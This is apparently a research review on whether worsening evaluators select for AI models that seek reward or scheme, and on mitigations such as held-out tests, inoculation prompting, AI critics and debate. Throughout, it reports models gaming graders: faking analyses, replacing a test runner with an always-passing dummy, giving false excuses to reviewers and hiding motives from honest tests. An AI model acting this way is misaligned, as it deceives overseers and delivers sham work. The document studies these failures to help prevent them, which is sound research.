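Alex Mallen's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to predict which causes of behavior training will strengthen. It treats behavior as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that make some actions more likely. A simple one might make a robot reach for any trash in front of it. A motivation is a pattern that steers the model toward actions it expects to bring about a particular result, such as a high score. The prediction takes four steps:

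1. Work out what each motivation would lead the model to do during training.
2. Work out how much reward that behavior would earn.
3. Expect reinforcement to give more influence to the motivations behind the best-rewarded behavior.
4. Adjust for how likely each motivation was to arise in the first place.

Mallen calls a motivation "fit" to the extent that the behavior it causes gets it reinforced. For his coding agent, which earns reward from tests and a reward model, a motivation to write correct code does well but isn't the fittest, because some of the tests may be faulty. The agent would earn more reward if it also passed the faulty tests and wrote whatever the reward model overrates. The intended motivation is the fittest only if doing what the developers meant always earns the highest reward, which isn't the case when the score is flawed.

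Three kinds of model could earn the maximum reward in this scenario, and all three would fake the analysis in the research report if the evaluator couldn't tell.

| Kind of model | What it pursues | Why it would fake the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or something else close to what gets its behavior reinforced | The fake scores well |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that requires influence after training | A high score helps its goal survive training |
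| Mixture of narrower drives | Many small things that training happened to reward, such as complete-looking sections | A missing section goes against those drives |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes some fitness-seekers that want reward on the current task and others, called influence-seekers, that want to remain in use. Influence-seekers would give up a reward if taking it might lead developers to retrain or withdraw the model. Another possible variety sees itself as a helpful assistant but believes that users want whatever gets rewarded in training. Real models would probably have a mix of these motivations.

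The fourth step matters because developers stop training before it eliminates all but the fittest motivations. Mallen compares this step to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the new evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Intended motivations may be more likely from the outset because developers describe them to the model at length. A single general goal may take fewer of the model's parameters to represent than hundreds of separate habits, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits have a speed advantage because the model can act on them without first reasoning about reward. Schemers need the most reasoning, since they must also work out why reward serves their long-term goal.

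These considerations don't yield numbers, and researchers disagree about their relative weight. Mallen also doubts that the method will work once AI systems do most AI development, since they might shape new models' motivations directly. The method is most useful for the near future, and for comparing cases where the priors stay the same and only the evaluator gets worse.

### Calculating the training advantage

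For a whole training run, the training advantage adds up the gains on each type of task and subtracts the costs:

training advantage = Σ (share of training × chance of an exploitable error × reward gained) − costs

The sum is over task types. The chance of an exploitable error is the fraction of attempts in which the evaluator would make a mistake that the model can predict and use. The reward gained is how much more reward the model receives on such an attempt than an intended-goal model would.

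The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a report with a convincing analysis scores 1, and one that admits the analysis failed scores 0.5. Assuming for now that faking has no downside, a successful fake gains 0.5. On easy tasks, the agent fails 10 percent of the time and can recognize a blind spot in the evaluator in a fifth of those cases, so it has a chance to fake successfully on 2 percent of easy tasks. On hard tasks, it fails half the time and can recognize a blind spot in 40 percent of those cases, so it has that chance on 20 percent of hard tasks. Later the developer trains on more hard tasks, and the evaluator's blind spots grow to cover 80 percent of the failures on them.

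| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Training advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% of training, chance 0.02 | 30% of training, chance 0.2 | 0.007 + 0.030 = 0.037 |
| Later | 40% of training, chance 0.02 | 60% of training, chance 0.4 | 0.004 + 0.120 = 0.124 |

The advantage more than triples when the mix of tasks changes and the evaluator also gets worse. Either change alone would have less than doubled it, raising it to 0.064 if only the mix of tasks had changed and to 0.067 if only the evaluator had got worse.

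The model will sometimes misjudge the evaluator, which reduces the benefit of pursuing its approval. If the evaluator catches one in five of the fakes the model expects to pass and scores them 0, the model loses 0.5 on each of those, and its average gain per fake falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The two advantages then shrink to 0.022 and 0.074. Reasoning about the evaluator also takes time, which lowers the model's reward if the developer penalizes long answers.

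A simple equation from evolutionary biology illustrates how much such differences could matter. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and *Physics of RL* (2026) both build on versions of it to study reinforcement learning. If one pattern earns *A* more reward than its rival, its odds of controlling an attempt grow by a factor of e^(*At*) over *t* units of training. If evaluator modeling controls 1 percent of attempts at the start, after 60 units it would control about 9 percent with an advantage of 0.037 and about 95 percent with an advantage of 0.124.

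The units are arbitrary and real training is much more complicated, but the equation shows how priors and rewards interact. If evaluator modeling had started at 0.01 percent, the larger advantage would have brought it to only 15 percent in the same time, so a low prior can keep evaluator modeling in the minority for a whole training run. A low prior helps much less if training runs longer, because a starting share a hundred times smaller only doubles the time needed to reach one half. With any lasting advantage, evaluator modeling eventually becomes dominant, so the practical question is whether training ends before that happens.

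### Gaining reward by shifting effort

Besides faking, a model that predicts its evaluator's judgments can gain by moving effort from whatever the evaluator never checks to what counts toward its score, as it can when a rubric omits criteria. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies a result from economics to prove that an agent driven partly by its score will put too little effort into whatever the score leaves out. If people give the scores and find it hard to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the same reasoning predicts flattery. The paper notes that Perez and colleagues documented this pattern in 2023.

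The paper also argues that this problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair needs checking, there are 55 things to check for an agent with 10 tools (10 tools and 45 pairs) and 210 for an agent with 20. An evaluator able to check five things per tool would cover 91 percent of them for the first agent and 48 percent for the second.

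These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The proof assumes that the score already influences the agent's behavior to some degree, so it can't establish that training will produce such an agent. The argument about tools counts every interaction as a separate quality, although many interactions may hardly matter and one test of the finished product may cover hundreds of them. That argument gives a reason to expect gaps in evaluation to grow as agents become more complex, but it is a weak basis for estimating how fast.

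### Errors that a model can't exploit

If evaluators only became less consistent on hard tasks, the model would have little to exploit. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted its rewards. In one version, they grouped all the attempts at a problem and reversed every test result in some of the groups. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct rewards, though given the uncertainty, the loss could have been almost three points.

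This tolerance fits the earlier formula for pass/fail scores, in which right answers still score 0.6 higher on average than wrong ones when both error rates are 20 percent. *Rate or Fate?* likewise concludes from the evolutionary equation that such errors mainly change how fast a model learns.

This is a good argument against treating all evaluator error as dangerous, but it doesn't apply to blind spots, because Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem. They say their controlled experiments do not represent persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with AI graders, the best reward on correctly scored problems was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. These were single runs, and the graders differed in both how often they erred and what kinds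 of errors they made.

Other experiments show what can happen when errors persist. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which an AI judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. By the end of training, 94 percent of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of error grows. The earlier evidence on reviewers suggests that both kinds grow, since people miss more when they are tired or rushed and also share particular blind spots.

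A model also cannot exploit a blind spot that it shares with its evaluator. If neither notices that a report uses the wrong statistical test, an intended-goal model gets the same undeserved reward as an evaluator-modeling model. Evaluator error could then become very large without giving the evaluator-modeling model any advantage in training. This might be common at the edge of science, where nobody yet knows which approach is right.

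This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, an agent can know whether it ran an analysis even if it can't judge the analysis. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted what they had left out when he asked, so they had information about the work that a reader of their summaries lacked. Second, an agent may find little to exploit in the hardest parts of a task but plenty in the ordinary parts, such as reading all the sources or repeating an experiment.

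Training can also reward good-looking work without the model noticing that it differs from good work. Mallen gives the example of a well-meaning model that loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer that a faulty test expects. Training might teach it to want to cheat, but it might instead teach it that developers want hard-coded answers. A model with that mistaken belief would behave like a fitness-seeker in training, but it would be easier to correct because it would stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this. Growing error therefore misleads even a well-meaning model about what its job is.

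### Behavior that never gets a reward

Reinforcement can only strengthen behavior the model tries. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some hacks that would have been rewarded. A model might also try a hack early, get caught a few times, and never discover the subtler version that works. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, where the strategies a model happens to explore first can determine what it finally learns. Some of the mathematics runs collapsed while the other five, with the same setup, did not, which illustrates the role of chance.

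Models also differ in how readily they find hacks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent when they were not explicitly asked to look for them. The researchers speculate that this is related to how slowly Qwen learned to hack during reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 discovered their first hacks fairly easily. The two researchers had heard that Anthropic had great trouble getting Claude to do so unless it was given hints about the hacks or trained on documents about them.

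Longer training makes a model more likely to discover a rare but useful hack. In a million attempts, a behavior that appears once in 10,000 would turn up about 100 times, while one that appears once in 10 million would have only about a 10 percent chance of turning up at all. A model is also more likely to find a hack if it can reason its way there instead of having to stumble on it.

Discovering an exploit isn't enough for a model to learn to use it if the exploit is rarely rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger words, the models did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A modest rise in evaluator error may therefore have no visible effect until exploitation is rewarded often enough, and a large effect after that.

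### Habits or a general drive?

A model that learns to exploit its evaluator may not have learned to pursue approval in general. It may, for example, have a habit of skipping difficult tests, which earns reward without the model thinking about a grader. A model with enough of these habits could score as well as a fitness-seeker on familiar tasks.

Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment gives this view its clearest support. They trained their two models on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable scoring, without telling them that exploits existed. They tried to design one set of tasks so that no single trick would always work, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote phrases like "let's cheat" before using such exploits.

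The models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but unevenly. They cheated best when the task resembled their training or the scoring was obvious. In a maze task, GPT-OSS usually didn't search for the file that computed its reward, though it exploited the file the few times it found it. The models often tried the first trick they came up with and gave up if it failed. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a wide range of exploits and a slight drive to use them. They found almost no other misaligned behavior, but caution that the training may have been too short or too narrow to produce anything more general.

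Another test of similar models suggests a more general drive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed scores, built on the same GPT-OSS and Kimi models. As in their work on o3, they taught copies of each model opposite beliefs about which programming style a grader rewards. Copies of the original GPT-OSS differed by 33 percentage points in how often they used a given style, while copies of the version trained to hack differed by 86. A learned set of hacks can't easily explain the increase, since the test involved harmless choices of style. The gap changed much less for the Kimi version, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

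The variety of training tasks may determine whether a model learns separate habits for different graders or a general drive to get the grader's approval. If training uses 100 kinds of grader equally often, the model can practice a habit suited to one of them in only 1 percent of its attempts, but it can practice working out what the grader rewards in all of them. *Physics of RL* describes this idea mathematically, assuming that each success with reasoning about reward makes such reasoning more likely on other tasks. In its equations, the general strategy becomes dominant if the tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. This requires that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Nobody has tested the equations on a real training run.

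Developers' commercial choices may supply the variety. If experts write a separate rubric for every task, a habit that satisfies one rubric may fail on the next, while a model that can guess what a rubric contains will do well on most of them. Habits are much more likely to keep working if a developer uses one reward model and one style of test for everything. Mallen thinks training might well be narrow enough for habits to succeed.

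The distinction doesn't affect the training advantage, but it matters when a model is given work unlike its training. On such work, a habit may produce the wrong behavior or have no effect. A fitness-seeker would estimate what someone might check and focus on that. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) calls the result "Potemkin work", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

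### Testing for approval-seeking

Models are selected by reward in training and again when developers choose which ones to release. Developers can keep some of their best tests out of training and use them to look for models that cheat. These tests can also be more careful than the training scores, because a developer needs far fewer of them and can have specialists spend days on each. A fitness-seeker that only wants a high score on the current task should be fairly easy to catch. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in isolation. Such a fitness-seeker would accept, even if it understood that the developers would then retrain it.

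How much assurance a held-out test provides depends on how often training produces approval-pursuing models. Suppose the test catches 80 percent of these models and passes every intended-goal model. If 30 of 100 training runs produce an approval-pursuing model, 6 of the 76 models that pass will pursue approval, or about 8 percent. If 90 runs do, 18 of the 28 that pass will, or about 64 percent. The test therefore provides much weaker assurance when training strongly favors approval-pursuing models, which is also when developers most need it.

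Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training against the warning signs, they may remove the models that are easy to detect and keep those that hide their motivations. An influence-seeker would turn down the offer in an honest test because accepting would expose it. A reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve such offers. A developer can avoid this by using the tests only to measure, but if every new version fails, it must release a model that visibly misbehaves, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors.

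This argument is theoretical, and no experiment in these essays shows an influence-seeker arising this way. Testing is still useful under this argument, though more for fixing the training than for filtering its results. A visible failure gives a developer reason to improve the rewards that caused it, which lowers the advantage for every later model.

### Changing the instructions

A developer who can't fix the score may be able to change the model's instructions instead. Inoculation prompting permits the exploit during training, so an intended-goal model uses it too and earns the same reward as an evaluator-modeling model. The reward gained in the formula therefore falls to zero, even though the evaluator is as easy to fool as before.

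*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation prompting with two ways of punishing detected hacks. The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a programming task where it could overwrite the tests and in medical conversations where part of the reward was for flattery. Models trained with the best intervention performed as well as models trained where hacking was impossible.

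Yudelson and Ivanov instead added an emphatic instruction partway through training never to exploit the scoring, but kept rewarding exploits. Cheating and reward both dropped at first but soon rose again, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the instruction. An instruction that conflicts with the reward can therefore quickly lose its effect.

Inoculation prompting is difficult to apply to real customers' requests, and models may also carry the permitted behavior into situations where nobody permitted it. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that it can still generalize badly. Redwood Research recommends combining it with a smaller amount of ordinary training in which the developer takes great care over the scores.

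The method also leaves the model's ability unchanged. If the agent spends its training producing impressive fakes on request, it may sincerely try to do a proper analysis when a customer needs one, but it will have had little practice. Evaluator error would then cause weak performance on hard-to-check work instead of a drive for approval. That is safer, since the model would presumably admit what it couldn't do, but customers still wouldn't get good work.

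### When the inference holds

More evaluator error gives evaluator-modeling models a larger training advantage under these conditions:

- The added errors are persistent and favor some attempts at a task over others.
- The model knows something about its work that the evaluator doesn't, and can predict which faults will pass often enough to profit after the costs of getting caught.
- It tries such behavior at least occasionally during training.
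- An intended-goal model following the same training instructions would not do the same thing.

The second condition has the least direct evidence, because researchers have rarely measured how well models predict what their evaluators will miss. The third becomes easier to meet as the amount of training increases. The fourth is the easiest for developers to change.

That advantage shapes the released model only if training lasts long enough to overcome the priors and the developer's tests either miss the result or don't lead to a fix. It produces a general drive for approval only if the tasks are also varied enough that working out what a grader wants earns more reward than a collection of habits. A developer could therefore see exploitation spread through its training long before any model has such a drive. Growing error is stronger evidence for the spread of apparent-success-seeking than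 for the emergence of fitness-seekers.

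## How much AI reviewers reduce evaluator error

A developer who can't afford more expert time can ask another AI model to look for flaws before anyone scores the work. This model, which researchers call a critic, reads the task and the work, then writes comments that point to specific problems. Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it, so a good critic could help an evaluator catch many more flaws with little extra effort.

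For the research report in the earlier example, the developer would have to decide:

- whether the critic sees only the finished text or also the data files and the record of what the agent did
- whether to ask it for any flaw or for particular ones, such as an analysis that the agent never ran
- whether to use a copy of the agent, a related model, or another company's model
- whether a person reads the comments and decides, or the critic's verdict stands
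- whether the verdict only determines what happens to this report, or also becomes the agent's reward in training.

### How a developer trains a critic

OpenAI built an early critic, CriticGPT, in 2024 to help people judge code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it from a GPT-4 model:

1. Contractors insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describe the bug as if they had caught it in review. They try to choose bugs that an existing critic misses at least once in three attempts.
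2. The contractors compare four critiques of the altered code and rate them, noting whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it invented others.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Like any model trained on human ratings, a critic trained this way could learn to make complaints that merely sound convincing. The planted bugs limit this problem by giving raters one flaw they know is real. When McAleese and colleagues left these bugs out, raters agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were much worse.

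Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT alone. This is a reason to have a person make the final judgment, at least when that person can tell which comments are wrong.

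OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its comment substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Without a critic, second raters did this for 6 percent of answers. The two rates aren't fully comparable because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, though selecting answers that deserve another look is useful in itself.

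Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for training. The code samples were short and never spanned several files, so the results don't show how well a critic would do on a week of an agent's work.

### What current code reviewers catch

More recent reviewers can open a whole codebase and run it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the same 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based mainly on additional tests. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and an "effort" setting controlled how much work they did.

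| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer, with reviewers rejecting correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9 percent) across all settings. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests reject about 17 percent of the Django changes that pass the benchmark. At that rate, a reviewer that accepts 45 percent of wrong changes and 91 percent of correct ones would reduce the proportion of accepted changes that are wrong from 17 to about 9 percent.

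These figures may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Without those 32, the study no longer establishes that more effort reduces misses. Reviews cost an average of about 9 cents for Opus and half a cent for Haiku, so a developer could afford one for every attempt in training.

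Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of security flaws AI models find on a benchmark called CyberGym rose from under 20 percent in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Models can often test for a suspected security flaw by making the program crash, but a reviewer has no such test when a program runs smoothly and applies the wrong rule.

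*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this difference in three small experiments, each with five planted bugs. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake about leap years, every time. The second set of bugs broke rules of particular professions. Claude caught three of those in all five attempts and another in four of the five, but it never caught the last, which used the wrong method for estimating interest rates between two dates. An earlier version of that experiment included code comments that stated the rules, and Zietsman removed them because they gave the answers away.

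The third experiment compared four reviewers on another five professional rules. Each had five attempts per bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a day begins in the gas market | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can't be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
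| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all five attempts, Claude missed the fuel bug and asserted that the swapped values were the correct rule. Tests that stated the rules caught every bug, but their author knew where the bugs were. The experiments used only a few bugs, chosen to make this point, so they can't establish how often reviewers miss such errors in ordinary code. But they suggest that what a developer tells a critic can matter as much as the choice of critic. A critic that works from an expert's incomplete rubric will often miss what the rubric omits.

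Written requirements may also make reviews more useful to programmers. Zietsman cites an industrial study by Wang and colleagues in which developers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestions 90.9 percent more often when the reviewer worked from human-written specifications. Adoption is only an indirect sign of accuracy, since developers may accept bad suggestions and ignore good ones.

### When findings outrun checking and repair

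Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large real-world trial of using AI to find flaws. Since April 2026, it has given partners access to Anthropic's Mythos models to look for security flaws. Anthropic also reports some of its own findings to the maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a public dashboard.

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
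| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger that tracks individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Maintainers have therefore fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws by the first count and about 12 percent by the second.

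The backlog is also growing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculates that findings rose by 11,813 between early September and early November, while those marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but the figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every attack route without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

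In training, the shortage of people to check the findings matters more than slow repairs, because a developer can lower the score of flawed code without fixing it. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it reports findings, and the outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. If a critic's complaints lowered the reward directly, the model would learn mostly from complaints that nobody had checked.

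It is hard to tell how many of those complaints would be wrong. The outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. A reward based on the critic's severity ratings could therefore penalize minor faults too heavily, even if every fault were real.

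### When the agent misleads its reviewer

An agent usually describes its own work and may have learned to describe it favorably, whereas Django's code was not written to persuade a reviewer. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that a separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of simple projects when he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder projects, the agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers missed cheating much more often without such instructions.

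When agents launched their own reviewers, they also sometimes wrote instructions that led to a gentler review. If a reviewer objected that part of a task was missing, an agent might reply that it had run short of time, although it had no deadline. AI reviewers often accepted such excuses. Greenblatt found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

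He then tailored prompts and extra checks to the problems he was seeing. By his estimate, these measures solved about 80 percent of one aspect of the problem and about 50 percent of a related one. They relied on his judgment about what was going wrong, and he expects a general-purpose version to do worse. His estimates are rough, but there is little other evidence on this kind of long, hard-to-check work.

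*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers limited support for hiding the agent's account from the reviewer. It compares models that reviewed their own work with and without the conversation that produced it. Removing the conversation raised a combined measure of accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The benefit may be larger when the agent has learned to oversell its work. However, a reviewer that never sees the agent's claims can't check whether they are true, so it may be better to give it the claims along with the evidence needed to test them.

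### When reviewers miss the same flaws

Adding a second critic helps most if it catches what the first one misses. As with the two kinds of grader compared earlier, two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of flaws jointly miss 4 percent if their misses are independent and 20 percent if their misses coincide. For anything in between, when each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

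*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.21 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. If misses were correlated to the same degree, a second reviewer would still catch almost two thirds of what the first one missed. Further reviewers would add much less. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula for correlated measurements, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21). By the same formula, no number of similar judges would be worth more than about five.

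An average can hide questions on which nearly every model makes the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered multiple-choice legal questions wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 percent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

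A developer could keep a lone correct reviewer from being outvoted by rejecting any work that at least one reviewer objects to. But adding reviewers would then produce more false alarms, and someone would have to check the objections. If each reviewer independently rejects 9 percent of sound work, two reviewers would together reject 17 percent and ten would reject 61 percent.

Models' errors may also become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, along with greater similarity between models from the same developer. Both studies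 used models that are now old, and choosing the same wrong option on a test doesn't show that models would overlook the same flaw in a long project. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make errors in the same places when grading against rubrics.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a more capable Llama model as 67 percent. A critic that is a copy of the agent may therefore score the agent's work too highly.

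A critic from another company isn't enough if that critic is weaker. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but couldn't run it.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
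|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

As a reviewer, Codex fixed no more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, and it broke many more of Claude's correct solutions. When Codex wrote the solutions, both reviewers helped, but Claude helped more. In these results, the reviewer's ability mattered more than its independence. This is a problem when training the most capable model, because any critic from another family is likely to be weaker. Giving a critic different information, such as test results or the data files, may be a more reliable way to make its errors differ from the author's.

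### Checking finished work and training against the critic

The share of flaws an AI critic catches in testing is a fair guide to how well it will filter similar finished work. If the critic's verdicts are used as a reward to train the model that produces the work, that share can fall even though the critic hasn't changed, because training removes the flaws it catches and leaves those it misses.

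Suppose the agent fakes an analysis either by making up a number, which the critic catches 95 percent of the time, or by writing a script that generates realistic but false output files, which the critic catches 30 percent of the time. If nine out of ten fakes are initially made-up numbers, the critic catches 88.5 percent overall. But making up a number earns an average reward of 0.05 and generating false files earns 0.7, so training shifts the agent toward false files and the catch rate falls toward 30 percent. Doing the analysis would earn more than either fake only if the agent succeeded at it more than 70 percent of the time.

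Repeated reviews can have a similar effect without any training. If a critic has an independent 80 percent chance of catching a flaw in each review, an agent that keeps the flaw but rewrites its report after each rejection has a 67 percent chance of getting it through within five attempts. Greenblatt noticed something like this in long projects where agents ran regular reviews to decide what to do next. When he later had a separate reviewer assess such a project, the reviewer's judgment seemed somewhat worse than usual. He suspects that revising the work to pass one kind of review had also made it more likely to pass a slightly different kind.

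If he is right, keeping a second critic out of training gives only partial protection. A developer could also retrain the critic on flaws it has missed, as OpenAI did when contractors wrote bugs to get past successive versions of its critic. This works only while someone can still find those flaws, for example by having experts regrade a sample of the work the critic approved.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly a critic's catch rate falls during training. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would compare models trained with and without a critic's help, but it was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and warned that a critic might introduce consistent biases that made training worse. Extreme cases of this occurred in the small experiments where models learned to submit empty answers that an AI judge accepted. A careful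 critic with access to the files would be much harder to fool.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much a critic reduces the training advantage of faking. If an agent fails half the time and the evaluator catches 60 percent of its fakes, the advantage is 0.2. A critic that catches half of the remaining fakes, close to what the best reviewers achieved on Django changes that had already passed tests, would reduce it to 0.1. If training then made the critic catch only a fifth of the remaining fakes, the advantage would rise back to 0.16.

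## How much debate, decomposition and generalization from easier tasks could help

A critic's complaints help only if the evaluator can tell which are right. On the hardest work, the agent may have a plausible reply to every complaint, and an evaluator who couldn't judge the work may be no better at judging an argument about it. Developers could have the agent and the critic argue in front of a judge, split the work into parts that people can judge, or train the agent on easier tasks and hope its good behavior carries over. Each approach depends on an assumption that, if true, would stop evaluator error from growing as tasks get harder.

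### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. A common version has five steps:

1. One model does the task.
2. A second model, often a copy of the first, argues that the work is wrong.
3. The first model replies, and the exchange may continue for several rounds.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides who is right.
5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

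Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debate over a large pull request. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The opponent then disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

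Debate assumes that an honest debater can reduce a dispute over any serious flaw to a small question, and that the judge will answer that question correctly. The judge's job would then hardly grow with the task. If each exchange halved the part in dispute, 20 exchanges would narrow a million lines of code to one.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the passage a question was about, which may partly be because the debaters quoted useful evidence from it. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. Both studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model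 argues for one answer. Researchers often made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

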